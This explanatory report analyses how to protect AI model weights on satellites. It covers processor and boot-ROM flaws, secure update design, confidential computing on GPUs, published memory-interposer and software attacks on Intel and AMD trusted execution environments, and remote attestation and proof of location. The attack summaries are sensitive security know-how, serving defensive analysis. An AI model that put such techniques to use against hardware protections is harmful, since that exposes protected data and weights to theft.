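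**EntrySign.** Processors contain *microcode*, low-level instructions that determine how they carry out ordinary instructions. AMD distributes microcode fixes as signed patches, but in February 2025 Google researchers and AMD disclosed that an attacker could bypass the signature check. According to Google's explanation, quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2025), the check relied on a function called CMAC. CMAC is meant to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key, and it isn't a safe substitute for a hash if an attacker knows that key.

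The flaw affects five generations of AMD's Zen processors and can undermine SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential computing. Exploiting it requires administrator rights, which a satellite's operator normally has. A developer that rents space on someone else's satellite relies on SEV-SNP or something like it to keep that operator out.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and that updating the operating system isn't enough. A patch doesn't change the microcode built into the processor. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* notes that the patch lasts only for the current session, so the machine has to load it again at every start. An operator could send a new BIOS to a satellite if the manufacturer supplied one for that hardware. The update would be risky, because a computer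 with a damaged BIOS may not start.

**The i.MX boot ROM.** A flaw in the boot ROM would be the worst kind to discover in orbit, because nobody can rewrite the ROM. NXP's *ERR010873 ROM* (2017) describes how a specially made certificate could get past the signature check in many of the company's i.MX processors and let the chip start unapproved software. NXP offered corrected silicon but no software workaround.

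*NXP i.MX Product Family* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, classes the flaw as not remotely exploitable. NXP considers a remote attack unlikely but possible, because a bad certificate could arrive in an over-the-air update, or malware already on the device could use the flaw to survive a restart. NXP's warning is more relevant to a satellite, which nobody can physically reach but which depends on updates. The remaining defence is to check each update thoroughly before it reaches the boot ROM. This reduces the risk, but the check runs in ordinary software, which an intruder may already control.

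Space Fabric's main processor belongs to one of the affected families. Newer revisions of the chips have a corrected ROM, so a builder can avoid the problem by checking the revision before launch. On a board with the old ROM, an attacker could use the flaw to replace the program that prepares reports with their own software, and both secure elements might sign the reports it produces.

### Updates that nobody can repair by hand

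Three of these four flaws could be fixed remotely in at least some cases, which is a strong reason to build unreachable hardware that accepts updates. But attackers can also exploit an update channel, and a failed update can permanently disable the machine. *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a satellite design that handles both risks. It uses chips containing an FPGA, a set of circuits that the owner can rearrange by loading a new file. Many research projects use such chips for AI in space, mostly for tasks like spotting clouds in images.

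In AegisSat, the ground station signs each update and adds a sequence number and a timestamp so that an attacker cannot reuse a recorded command. The satellite stores the update in protected memory and checks it there before using any of it. If the check fails, the satellite discards the file and logs an alert. It also compares version numbers, because an attacker might otherwise send an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. The operator schedules the update for an idle period with steady power and temperature.

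If the new software is unstable and stops sending regular signals that it is working, a *watchdog timer* returns the satellite to a *golden image*, a tested copy of the software that later updates can't overwrite. Some designs also keep two writable copies, so the operator can try a new version in one and leave the working version in the other.

The golden image conflicts with the ban on old versions. The satellite has to accept it in an emergency, but the image is as old as the satellite and after a few years may contain publicly known flaws. An attacker could deliberately cause failures to make the satellite load it. Sealed keys limit the damage because the golden image produces a different register value from the current software, so it can't unlock weights that the owner sealed to that software. The image only needs to communicate with the ground and receive a repair.

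Li and colleagues tested the update process on a development board, with a program acting as the ground station. In 25 trials of each, loading a tiny image-recognition circuit took an average of 495 milliseconds, and loading a simple arithmetic circuit took 528. The results suggest that the security checks are practical on a small chip. However, they don't include measurements of recovery from a failed update, which a satellite owner would most want to see. Updating the firmware of a large AI computer would also be a much bigger job.

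A golden image also can't help if the machine fails before it can select that image. Fuses add other risks because they can't be reset. Suppose an operator uses them to record the oldest acceptable version, and raises that number before the new version has run successfully. If the new version then fails, the satellite may reject the old one as well. If the fuses permit only one signing key, losing the private key would also prevent all further updates, since nobody could sign them. On land, a technician could replace the board in either case.

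Secure boot normally stops the machine when a check fails. Thummala, Rice and Falco argue in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* that spacecraft security should treat mission continuity as a basic design requirement, which favours booting some software even after a failed check. The owner of the weights may well prefer losing the satellite to having the model stolen, while the owner of the satellite would probably rather keep it running. If they are different companies, they need to settle this before launch, because the boot ROM will apply whatever rule it contains.

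Radiation makes such stops more likely. A particle can flip a bit in a key or a program, and the check that follows then fails just as it would after tampering. A particle can also destroy a component. Error-correcting memory and spare boards help, but they add mass and use more power.

A large enough quantum computer could also forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that these designs use. Li and colleagues consider quantum-resistant replacements largely unexplored on radiation-tolerant chips. Space Fabric's secure elements mainly support elliptic curves and cannot be reconfigured. The processor could sign with a newer method in software, but the private key would then be stored in the processor's memory instead of in a secure element.

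## Confidential computing and the attacks on it

Once a satellite's computer has shown that it started correctly, the developer can release the key to the weights, which the computer has to decrypt to use them. *Homomorphic encryption* would let a processor calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but it can't yet run large models at a useful speed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Confidential computing instead limits where decrypted weights exist and which people and programs can access them.

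### The path of the weights

Nvidia's design uses two trusted execution environments, one in the main processor (the CPU) and one in the GPU. The one in the CPU is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one, under the control of a program called the *hypervisor*. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU prevents the hypervisor and whoever operates it from reading the data inside. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX isolates single programs.

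The weights are stored encrypted on a drive. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair, puts the public key into its signed attestation report and sends the report to a key service. If the report passes its checks, the key service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends the encrypted key back. The host computer passes these messages along but can't read the weights' key. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them.

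| Place | State of the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Encrypted | Anyone who also has the key |
| Inside the CPU | Readable | Any program in the confidential virtual machine, including an intruder's |
| Memory modules next to the CPU | Encrypted | Nobody directly, though patterns in the encrypted data can reveal secrets |
| Link from CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Nobody except the two TEEs |
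| GPU memory | Readable on the Hopper generation, disputed for Blackwell | Programs that the virtual machine runs on the GPU, or someone who could probe the memory itself |
| GPU cores | Readable | The program that is running |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU can decrypt the weights and the CPU passes them on still encrypted. Nvidia's GPUs instead need a TEE in the CPU, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains. An operator could run the whole model in the CPU's TEE without a GPU, but *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters took 11 seconds per request this way, versus 0.4 seconds on a protected GPU.

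A TEE doesn't protect the weights from flaws in the software inside it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND therefore wants the developer to specify, audit and sign that software in advance for SL4 and SL5. RAND also wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks, and to generate the weights' encryption key itself and keep it inside.

Like a sealed key, a key kept in the TEE would let a satellite restart without contacting the ground. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in memory and be lost in a power failure. A data centre could then quickly load another copy of the model, but a satellite's owner might have to transmit the whole model again, which could take days over a slow link. A secure element on the board could hold a backup of the key, though the key would then also exist outside the TEE.

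### From Hopper to Blackwell

The H100 on Starcloud-1 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the first to offer a TEE in the GPU on a large scale. Hopper encrypts data sent from the CPU, but it doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. With several GPUs, the safe options were to encrypt the traffic and route it through the host, or to give one customer the whole group of GPUs. A satellite with a single H100 avoids the NVLink problem, but a frontier model needs many GPUs.

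Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two GPUs in a protected group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink, but at only about 10 megabytes per second with NVLink switched off, which is far too slow for a large model. Two customers on separate groups each saw only their own GPUs. A software bug prevented the researchers from running calculations on all eight GPUs together, the setup closest to running a frontier model.

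They also found that a customer can use attestation to check the virtual machine and the GPUs, but not the program that configures the NVLink switches or the routing tables that determine where traffic goes. A developer renting space on a satellite would have to trust the satellite's owner to set up both correctly. A developer with its own satellite would set up the switches itself, but could not tell from attestation reports whether an intruder had later changed their configuration.

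Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) report that it does. Yin and Wang write that the GPU only blocks outside access to the memory and leaves the data in it unencrypted. Calculations on the GPU barely slowed down in their measurements, which fits this account, but efficient encryption hardware might have given a similar result. The disagreement persists partly because Nvidia's system is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). It matters less because the memory is hard to reach. An H100's or B300's memory shares a package with the processor, so there is no slot where a thief could insert a device.

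### What the protection costs

Each Blackwell study ran the same workloads with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid used an Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, while Yin and Wang used the B300 server and a smaller machine with two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Both teams work for companies involved in confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, although they also published high ones.

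| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of serving speed with standard software | 34–39% for a small model on one GPU | 13–27%, depending on the model |
| Loss after software changes | Under 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight | About 9% for the model they examined most closely |
| Loss of training speed | 10–13% on eight GPUs | Not tested |

With confidential computing on, GPUs still calculate at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's test, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the CPU sends takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Bundling the instructions removes most of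 this delay. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long when the instructions were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled.

Yin and Wang got most of their improvement by changing one setting to stop the software from trying to copy data and calculate at the same time. With that setting, the protected and unprotected systems differed by about 1%. But an unprotected system runs faster with the original setting, so the fairer figure is the 9% in the table, which compares each system at its better setting. Asad and Grunseid's low figures also depend on the workload. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

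On a satellite with 72 GPUs, a 3% loss equals losing about two of them, and a 9% loss equals losing six or seven, about as many as would fail in the first year at Forethought's failure rate. Losses of this size are tolerable in exchange for protecting a valuable model. Asad and Grunseid also found that protection did not increase the GPUs' energy use, which matters on a satellite with a fixed power supply.

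Restarts are slower too. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters into a protected B300 took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with Yin and Wang's best version. At those speeds, a 1-terabyte model loaded through one GPU would take about 75 minutes with the standard software and a little over two minutes with theirs. The difference would matter on a satellite that radiation often forces to restart.

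Confidential computing also makes faults harder to diagnose. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed performance tracing and restricts precise timers on the GPU, because both could leak secrets. An engineer on land can compensate by swapping parts until the fault disappears, but a satellite operator has only remote diagnostics, and this mode removes some of them.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of AI chips

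Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to protect its data even if an attacker controls the CPU. The data should arrive encrypted from its original source, and only the chip should be able to decrypt it. Before decrypting anything, the chip has to block the host's access to the relevant memory, and it can restore that access only after encrypting the results. Nobody should be able to override this from the host, even with full administrator rights. Chips also have to encrypt all traffic between them and verify one another's identity without relying on the host.

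Even if the chip runs only signed code, including the small programs that carry out individual operations, it is still open to *composition attacks*, in which an intruder combines permitted operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Or the developer could merge many operations into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second option doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it may be more complicated for the developer.

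Blackwell does not meet these requirements. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE, so an attacker who breaks into that TEE may also be able to reach the weights on the GPU. The draft also finds that current products have no defence against composition attacks and that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. A satellite launched in 2027 will keep the chips it launches with.

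### Cheap devices on the memory bus

The CPU's dependence on separate memory modules is a weakness. In most servers the modules plug into slots, and the CPU encrypts what it writes to them. An interposer inserted between a module and its slot can't decrypt this data, but it can record the traffic or interfere with it. Researchers published four attacks of this type in 2025 and 2026.

The attacks exploit two shortcuts in the memory encryption of server processors. The encryption is *deterministic*, so the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who works out what some encrypted values stand for can recognise them when they appear again. The CPU also doesn't check that data is *fresh*, so if an attacker blocks a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX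 for personal computers had stronger protection but covered at most 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped the stronger protection on servers in order to cover up to a terabyte.

| Attack | Memory type | Technologies affected | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
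| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Low-cost board | Old data passed off as new, and forged TDX attestation reports |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. KU Leuven notes that someone with brief access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extracted the key in less than 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

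TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, which would have kept out most criminals, but Chuang and colleagues assembled theirs for less than $1,000. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Chuang and colleagues tested it on AMD's Zen 5 and on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, in Intel machines that were fully updated and officially trusted.

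Researchers with a stolen Intel key could defeat Nvidia's protection without touching a GPU. They presented a GPU attestation report from another computer as their own and ran AI workloads outside any trusted execution environment (TEE) while the checks passed. This supports Thiergart and colleagues' demand that an AI chip should not depend on the CPU for its security.

**DDRop**, from September 2026, is harder to notice. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), earlier DDR5 devices needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, whereas the new device is a compact board that runs at normal speed and takes minutes to install. Like TEE.fail, the attack works only if the attacker also controls the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

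None of the four studies tried to steal model weights, but patterns in encrypted data can expose weights too. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted them this way. A thief who can forge attestation reports may not need to analyze the encrypted data.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but says physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so owners of existing processors can't expect a fix.

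Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these technologies are supposed to protect against physical access. Many customers use them for that purpose because they don't want to trust the company that houses the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the design and its use. The vendors designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator. They never promised the physical protection that many customers assumed, but customers who rent a machine in somebody else's building are still exposed to physical attacks.

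Given the vendors' position, a commercial TEE is not sufficient by itself for weights at SL4 or SL5, because RAND's requirements include protection against physical attacks. Guards and locked racks have to provide that protection on land, while distance can provide much of it in orbit.

Intel has since announced that it will phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors in favour of TDX with added features, including trusted connections to other devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, reports that SGX will receive security updates until the early 2030s. This also matters to operators who use only TDX, because TDX attestation on the processors that Chuang and colleagues tested relies on the same Intel-signed component as SGX attestation. A satellite launched in late 2027 for a five-year mission would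 need support until late 2032, and the updates may end around then.

### What sealing prevents

All four memory attacks require someone to open the server and install a device. Once the facility is sealed, reaching the server takes a spacecraft or a salvage ship, so an attack that costs $50 on land requires the resources of a state. This is probably the best security argument for putting AI computers out of reach.

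But the same attacker may have access before sealing and could leave a device in place. The Battering RAM interposer, according to its designers, keeps "behaving transparently during startup and passing all trust checks" until someone activates it (The Hacker News, 2025), so a successful attestation before launch would not prove that the memory had no such device. DDRop's normal speed would also make a hidden device harder to detect with performance tests. The attacker would still need a way to activate the device later and, for attacks like DDRop, control of the satellite's software. The device would also have to survive the launch and years of radiation, and nobody appears to have published a test of that.

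A builder can X-ray the finished boards for added devices, and could solder the memory chips directly to the circuit board, leaving no slot for such a device. Neither measure helps if the attacker uses the device on the ground and then removes it. He could take an attestation key from the server in under an hour and leave nothing for an inspector to find. If the key was still valid after launch, he could use it to impersonate the satellite. This seems a more practical threat than a device that has to work in orbit, because the tools already exist and don't need to survive launch. Creating keys after launch, as Space Fabric does, protects those keys from this attack, but not the ones Intel and AMD install at the factory.

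### Attacks that need only software

Sealing does not protect against someone who controls the satellite's software. In 2026, researchers published several attacks that such a person could use, most of them on AMD's SEV-SNP.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor interferes with the startup of AMD's security processor, so that critical memory protections are never set up even though the startup checks pass. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that lets privileged software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Skyfall, unlike Mior, doesn't change memory or forge reports.

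*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) may be the most troubling result for hardware that nobody can replace. It shows how software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The secret is stored in fuses, so an operator can't change it after a theft. Milan is already several years old, and a satellite's builder can choose a newer processor, but even today's newest will be that old by the end of the mission.

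Intel's TDX has also had flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one that could let a malicious virtual machine read the memory of TDX's own control software one bit at a time. The attack comes from another customer's virtual machine rather than the hypervisor, so an operator can avoid it by running nothing else on the computer. This would be easy on a satellite that serves one model for one developer, but not possible on one that rents out its computing.

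*Side channels* are harder to rule out. They reveal secrets through things like timing, memory use or message size, often without the attacker having to bypass any protection. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* lists several published side-channel attacks on TDX and points out that attestation confirms which software is running but doesn't limit how much it leaks. A machine can therefore pass attestation while an intruder on the host observes it.

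These attacks are more serious for a developer that rents space on a satellite than for one that owns the satellite. If the developer owns it, an attacker has to break into the host before attacking the TEE. A developer that rents space lacks that first barrier, so after *Mior* it should be reluctant to put a valuable model on someone else's satellite if an affected AMD processor is the model's only protection.

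SpaceX's first orbital racks will probably be Nvidia Vera Rubin systems, which use Nvidia's own Arm-based CPUs instead of Intel or AMD processors. The published attacks on Intel and AMD processors don't apply directly to these CPUs, but nobody appears to have published comparable attacks or tests on them. Researchers will probably find any flaws first in racks on the ground, which will help a satellite's owner only if a software update can fix them.

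## Remote attestation and proof of location

A developer whose model weights are on a satellite may have to decide after every restart whether to send the decryption key. The developer needs evidence that the request for the key comes from the right machine, running the right software. Remote attestation provides most of that evidence. It is fairly reliable for checking the software and less reliable for checking the hardware, and on its own it doesn't show where the machine is.

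### From challenge to key

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic exchange, in which a verifier sends a challenge and the machine returns signed measurements. When the machine requests the key to a model, the full sequence is as follows.

1. The machine asks for the key, and the verifier replies with a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
2. The machine signs its measurements together with the nonce and a temporary public key that it has just created.
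3. The verifier checks the signature, using certificates that link the signing key to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurements match the expected values.
5. If everything is right, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. Suppose a satellite starts correctly on Monday, and an intruder records that day's report and alters the software on Tuesday. Without a nonce, the intruder could send Monday's report again to hide the change. The temporary key prevents anyone relaying the report from reading the reply.

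A machine with GPUs must also supply evidence about them. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the verifier checks reports from both the Intel processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if both reports are valid. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that includes the GPU's report in the data the CPU signs, which makes it harder to combine reports from two computers. This helps only while the CPU's signing key is secret, because anyone with that key can forge a CPU report that contains any GPU report.

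The key service must also run somewhere secure, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can give himself access simply by changing a policy. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that, but the developer has to secure the connection and write the code that checks the attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE that uses the weights, which is in effect what RAND's SL4 and SL5 require.

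The third option is awkward for a satellite that launches with its weights aboard, because if its TEE creates the key on the ground, the key exists while attackers can still reach the hardware. The developer could instead encrypt the weights with its own key, send that key once the satellite is in orbit, and have the TEE re-encrypt the weights with a new key that never leaves the TEE. The developer would still need the full exchange at least once, to send the first key.

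Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline until someone needs it. For a satellite, the log could be a useful alarm, because a key request that arrives while the satellite is running normally and hasn't restarted probably comes from another machine.

### What a valid report leaves open

| Question | What a valid report establishes |
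|---|---|
| Did the approved software start? | Yes, if the root of trust works and nobody else has its key |
| Is the report recent? | Yes, because it contains the nonce |
| Is the software free of flaws? | Nothing, since a flawed program still matches its expected measurement |
| Is the software still unaltered? | Usually nothing about what happened after startup |
| Is the hardware unaltered? | Nothing about hidden devices or changed circuits |
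| Are the links between GPUs set up correctly? | Only part of the answer on Nvidia's Blackwell servers |
| Where is the machine? | Nothing |

The expected values can also be wrong. They are calculated from the approved program, so if an attacker adds code while the developer is building that program, the altered version will pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest *reproducible builds* as one defence. A reproducible build always turns the same source code into exactly the same file, so several parties can build the program separately and compare the results. This would be particularly useful if one company owned the satellite and another owned the weights, because neither would have to trust a program that only the other had built.

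**Changes after startup.** *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes most attestation as a one-time check, usually at startup. A machine that passes can later load unauthorised code or start sending data out. The draft, from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, proposes repeated checks of the platform, the program files and the behaviour of the running software. A program inside or next to the protected environment compares the evidence with the expected values and sends out only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail.

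A check of the operating system's core may involve gigabytes of memory, so sending the owner only the verdict saves bandwidth, which suits a satellite with a slow link. However, the owner doesn't receive the evidence behind the verdict, and an intruder who took over the comparing program could perhaps keep reporting a pass.

One response Spina and colleagues suggest is withdrawing a failed machine's access to the key service. For model weights this comes late, because the machine already has the key and a decrypted copy of the model. Withdrawing access only stops it from getting the key again after a restart. The owner would also need a way to make the machine erase what it holds.

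**Links between GPUs.** On a Blackwell server, a customer can see whether the links look healthy but can't verify how the switches are configured. Yin and Wang suggest moving the program that controls the switches into a virtual machine that can be attested, and having the program sign the routing tables. Unless Nvidia has closed this gap in its newer racks, a 72-GPU satellite could send a valid attestation report even if its switches were misconfigured.

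Attestation can cover the model as well as the software running it. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the signed report to include measurements of the model, its inputs and its outputs, so that an outsider can check which model produced an answer. They built this for an Intel processor with an H100, the same type of GPU as on Starcloud-1, and it slowed common operations by less than 11%. Like Anthropic's prototype for checking a model's outputs, it could reveal that a model had been swapped, but not that it had been copied. The design also does not aim to protect against attackers who add devices to the memory or physically swap a GPU.

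### A convincing report from the wrong machine

All of these checks depend on only the genuine machine being able to sign reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel keys that let them sign any report they liked.

A developer's key service might accept any up-to-date Intel processor that runs the approved program. A thief could then buy the same model of server, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign the verifier's nonce and the correct measurements, along with a temporary public key of his own. He would pass every check and receive the key to the weights. If he had also recorded the encrypted weights on their way to the satellite, he could decrypt them without ever touching the satellite. The weights in orbit are therefore only as safe as the least protected machine that the key service would accept, which is probably on the ground.

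Chuang and colleagues mention the simple remedy of accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. Intel's reports contain an identifier unique to each processor, which the verifier can check against a list. This should work better for satellites than for ordinary data centres, because nobody replaces a satellite's processors after launch, so the list never has to change.

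The list doesn't stop a thief who extracted a listed processor's key before launch. Satellite builders also often keep a matching unit on the ground for testing. If the list includes that unit, perhaps so engineers can rehearse updates with the real model, a thief needs access only to the test laboratory.

A list also helps only those who trust the person who wrote it. A satellite's owner can watch the listed processors go into the rocket, but a developer that rents space on the satellite may have only the owner's word that the machine is in orbit, and would like proof.

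### Binding a report to a place on Earth

People who rent computers on land have the same problem, and researchers have tried several solutions. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) relies on a second root of trust. The data centre's operator certifies the TPM, or security chip, in each of its servers. The verifier then asks for one report from the processor and another from the TPM, and compares the measurements that appear in both.

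A dishonest host might try what *Proof of Cloud* calls a mix-and-match attack. He runs the protected virtual machine in his own building, where he can attach probes to the hardware, and forwards questions meant for the TPM to an honest server in a real data centre. To prevent this, the stronger version of the design ties the two reports to one machine. It seals the key that signs the second report so that only the approved host software can use it, and includes a hash of the matching public key in the processor's signed report.

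The researchers built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and proved its security mathematically. This proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, so it addresses misplaced machines more directly than stolen processor keys. It also assumes that the operator won't physically attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. The proof of location therefore depends on the operator's certificate and its good behaviour.

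A satellite's owner could certify a TPM in the same way before launch. After launch, trust would depend less on the owner's reputation than it does on land, because distance would make the hardware hard for the owner to attack. However, *Proof of Cloud* also assumes that nobody compromises a machine before it reaches the data centre, and a satellite is most likely to be attacked in the months before launch.

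*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a much weaker check that requires all later reports from a machine to come from the same internet address. This may make it harder to copy an encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. A satellite's traffic reaches the internet through ground stations, so its address would probably identify a network on Earth and reveal nothing about the computer in orbit.

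Timing gives better evidence on land. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must come from nearby:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used network response times to locate a rented B200 GPU. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the round trip from the nearest measuring point took 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 kilometres from that point. Combining 168 measuring points put it within 44 kilometres of the data centre where it was supposed to be, and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The result depends on having a measuring point nearby. In another test, the closest useful point could only show that the machine was within 3,168 kilometres, and the method ruled out nine of the 11 false locations.

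A host can add delay but can't remove it, so a slow answer doesn't prove that a machine is far away. A host could also pass the challenge to a machine in the approved place. To catch this, Alpay and Alpay measure small timing differences inside the GPU and use the pattern as the chip's fingerprint. The pattern stayed stable through six hours at full load and distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model. A satellite's owner would need that ability, because the most likely impostor is an identical machine on the ground.

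Timing can show that a machine is nearby but not that it is far away, so it can't confirm that a machine is in orbit. A signal takes at least about 3.3 milliseconds to reach a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and return, but an impostor beside the ground station could delay its reply to match. Timing works better for machines on the seabed. A reply over fibre within 0.1 milliseconds would show that a machine is within 10 kilometres of the shore station, although it could still be on dry land.

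*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) proposes adding a satellite's orbit to its digital certificate, so that others can check whether the satellite is in the expected position. A station with a directional antenna might then notice a signal coming from the wrong part of the sky. This would expose a transmitter on the ground, but it locates only the satellite's radio, and the computer that produced the message could be elsewhere.

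### Endorsements from many ground stations

Space Fabric, the satellite security design described earlier, uses many ground stations to establish where the computer is. An attacker might trick one station into misidentifying what it is connected to, but Rezabek and colleagues argue that taking over the direct links of many stations around the world at once would be hard.

The satellite's software contains a list of the stations' public keys. The list is part of what the machine measures at startup, so nobody can change it without changing the report. Once in orbit, the satellite creates its own keys and goes through the same steps with each station it passes.

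1. The station sends a signed greeting with a nonce and notes the time.
2. The satellite's TEE checks the station's signature. It replies with its public keys, an attestation report and a signature on the nonce.
3. The station checks the report, the signatures and the time taken. If all are right, it signs the satellite's public keys with a timestamp. This signature is an *endorsement*.
4. The satellite stores the endorsement. When it has enough from different stations, with timestamps close enough together, it combines them into a certificate and signs it.

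Anyone who knows the stations' public keys can check the certificate later. It needs this many endorsements:

t_GS + 2 t_ch + 1

Here t_GS is the number of corrupt stations, and t_ch is the number of communication channels the attacker can corrupt at once. For example, with 4 corrupt stations and 2 corrupted channels, the satellite needs 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 9 endorsements.

The corrupt stations will endorse anything, which accounts for the first term. The factor of two is there because an attacker can switch channels partway through the time window. In an example from Rezabek and colleagues, all timestamps must fall within 6 seconds, and the attacker can corrupt one channel at a time but must stay on it for at least 6 seconds. The attacker takes over the first station's channel at second 0, gets an endorsement at second 3, switches to another station's channel at second 6, and gets a second endorsement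 at second 7. The two endorsements are 4 seconds apart, so both count.

A shorter window for the timestamps wouldn't help, because the attacker could get the first endorsement just before he switches and the second just after, as close together as he liked. Each channel can therefore yield two false endorsements. In the illustration, the attacker can collect at most 4 + 4 = 8, so at least one of the nine must come from an honest station with a clean channel.

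Real satellites need a much longer window. Rezabek and colleagues estimate that a satellite in low orbit would need four to seven orbits, or 6 to 11 hours, to collect 7 to 10 endorsements, and they set the window to 12 hours. Each exchange takes less than a second and uses about 1.9 kilobytes, so the satellite would spend nearly all of that time waiting for the next station. A geostationary satellite always has the same stations in view, so it could finish within minutes.

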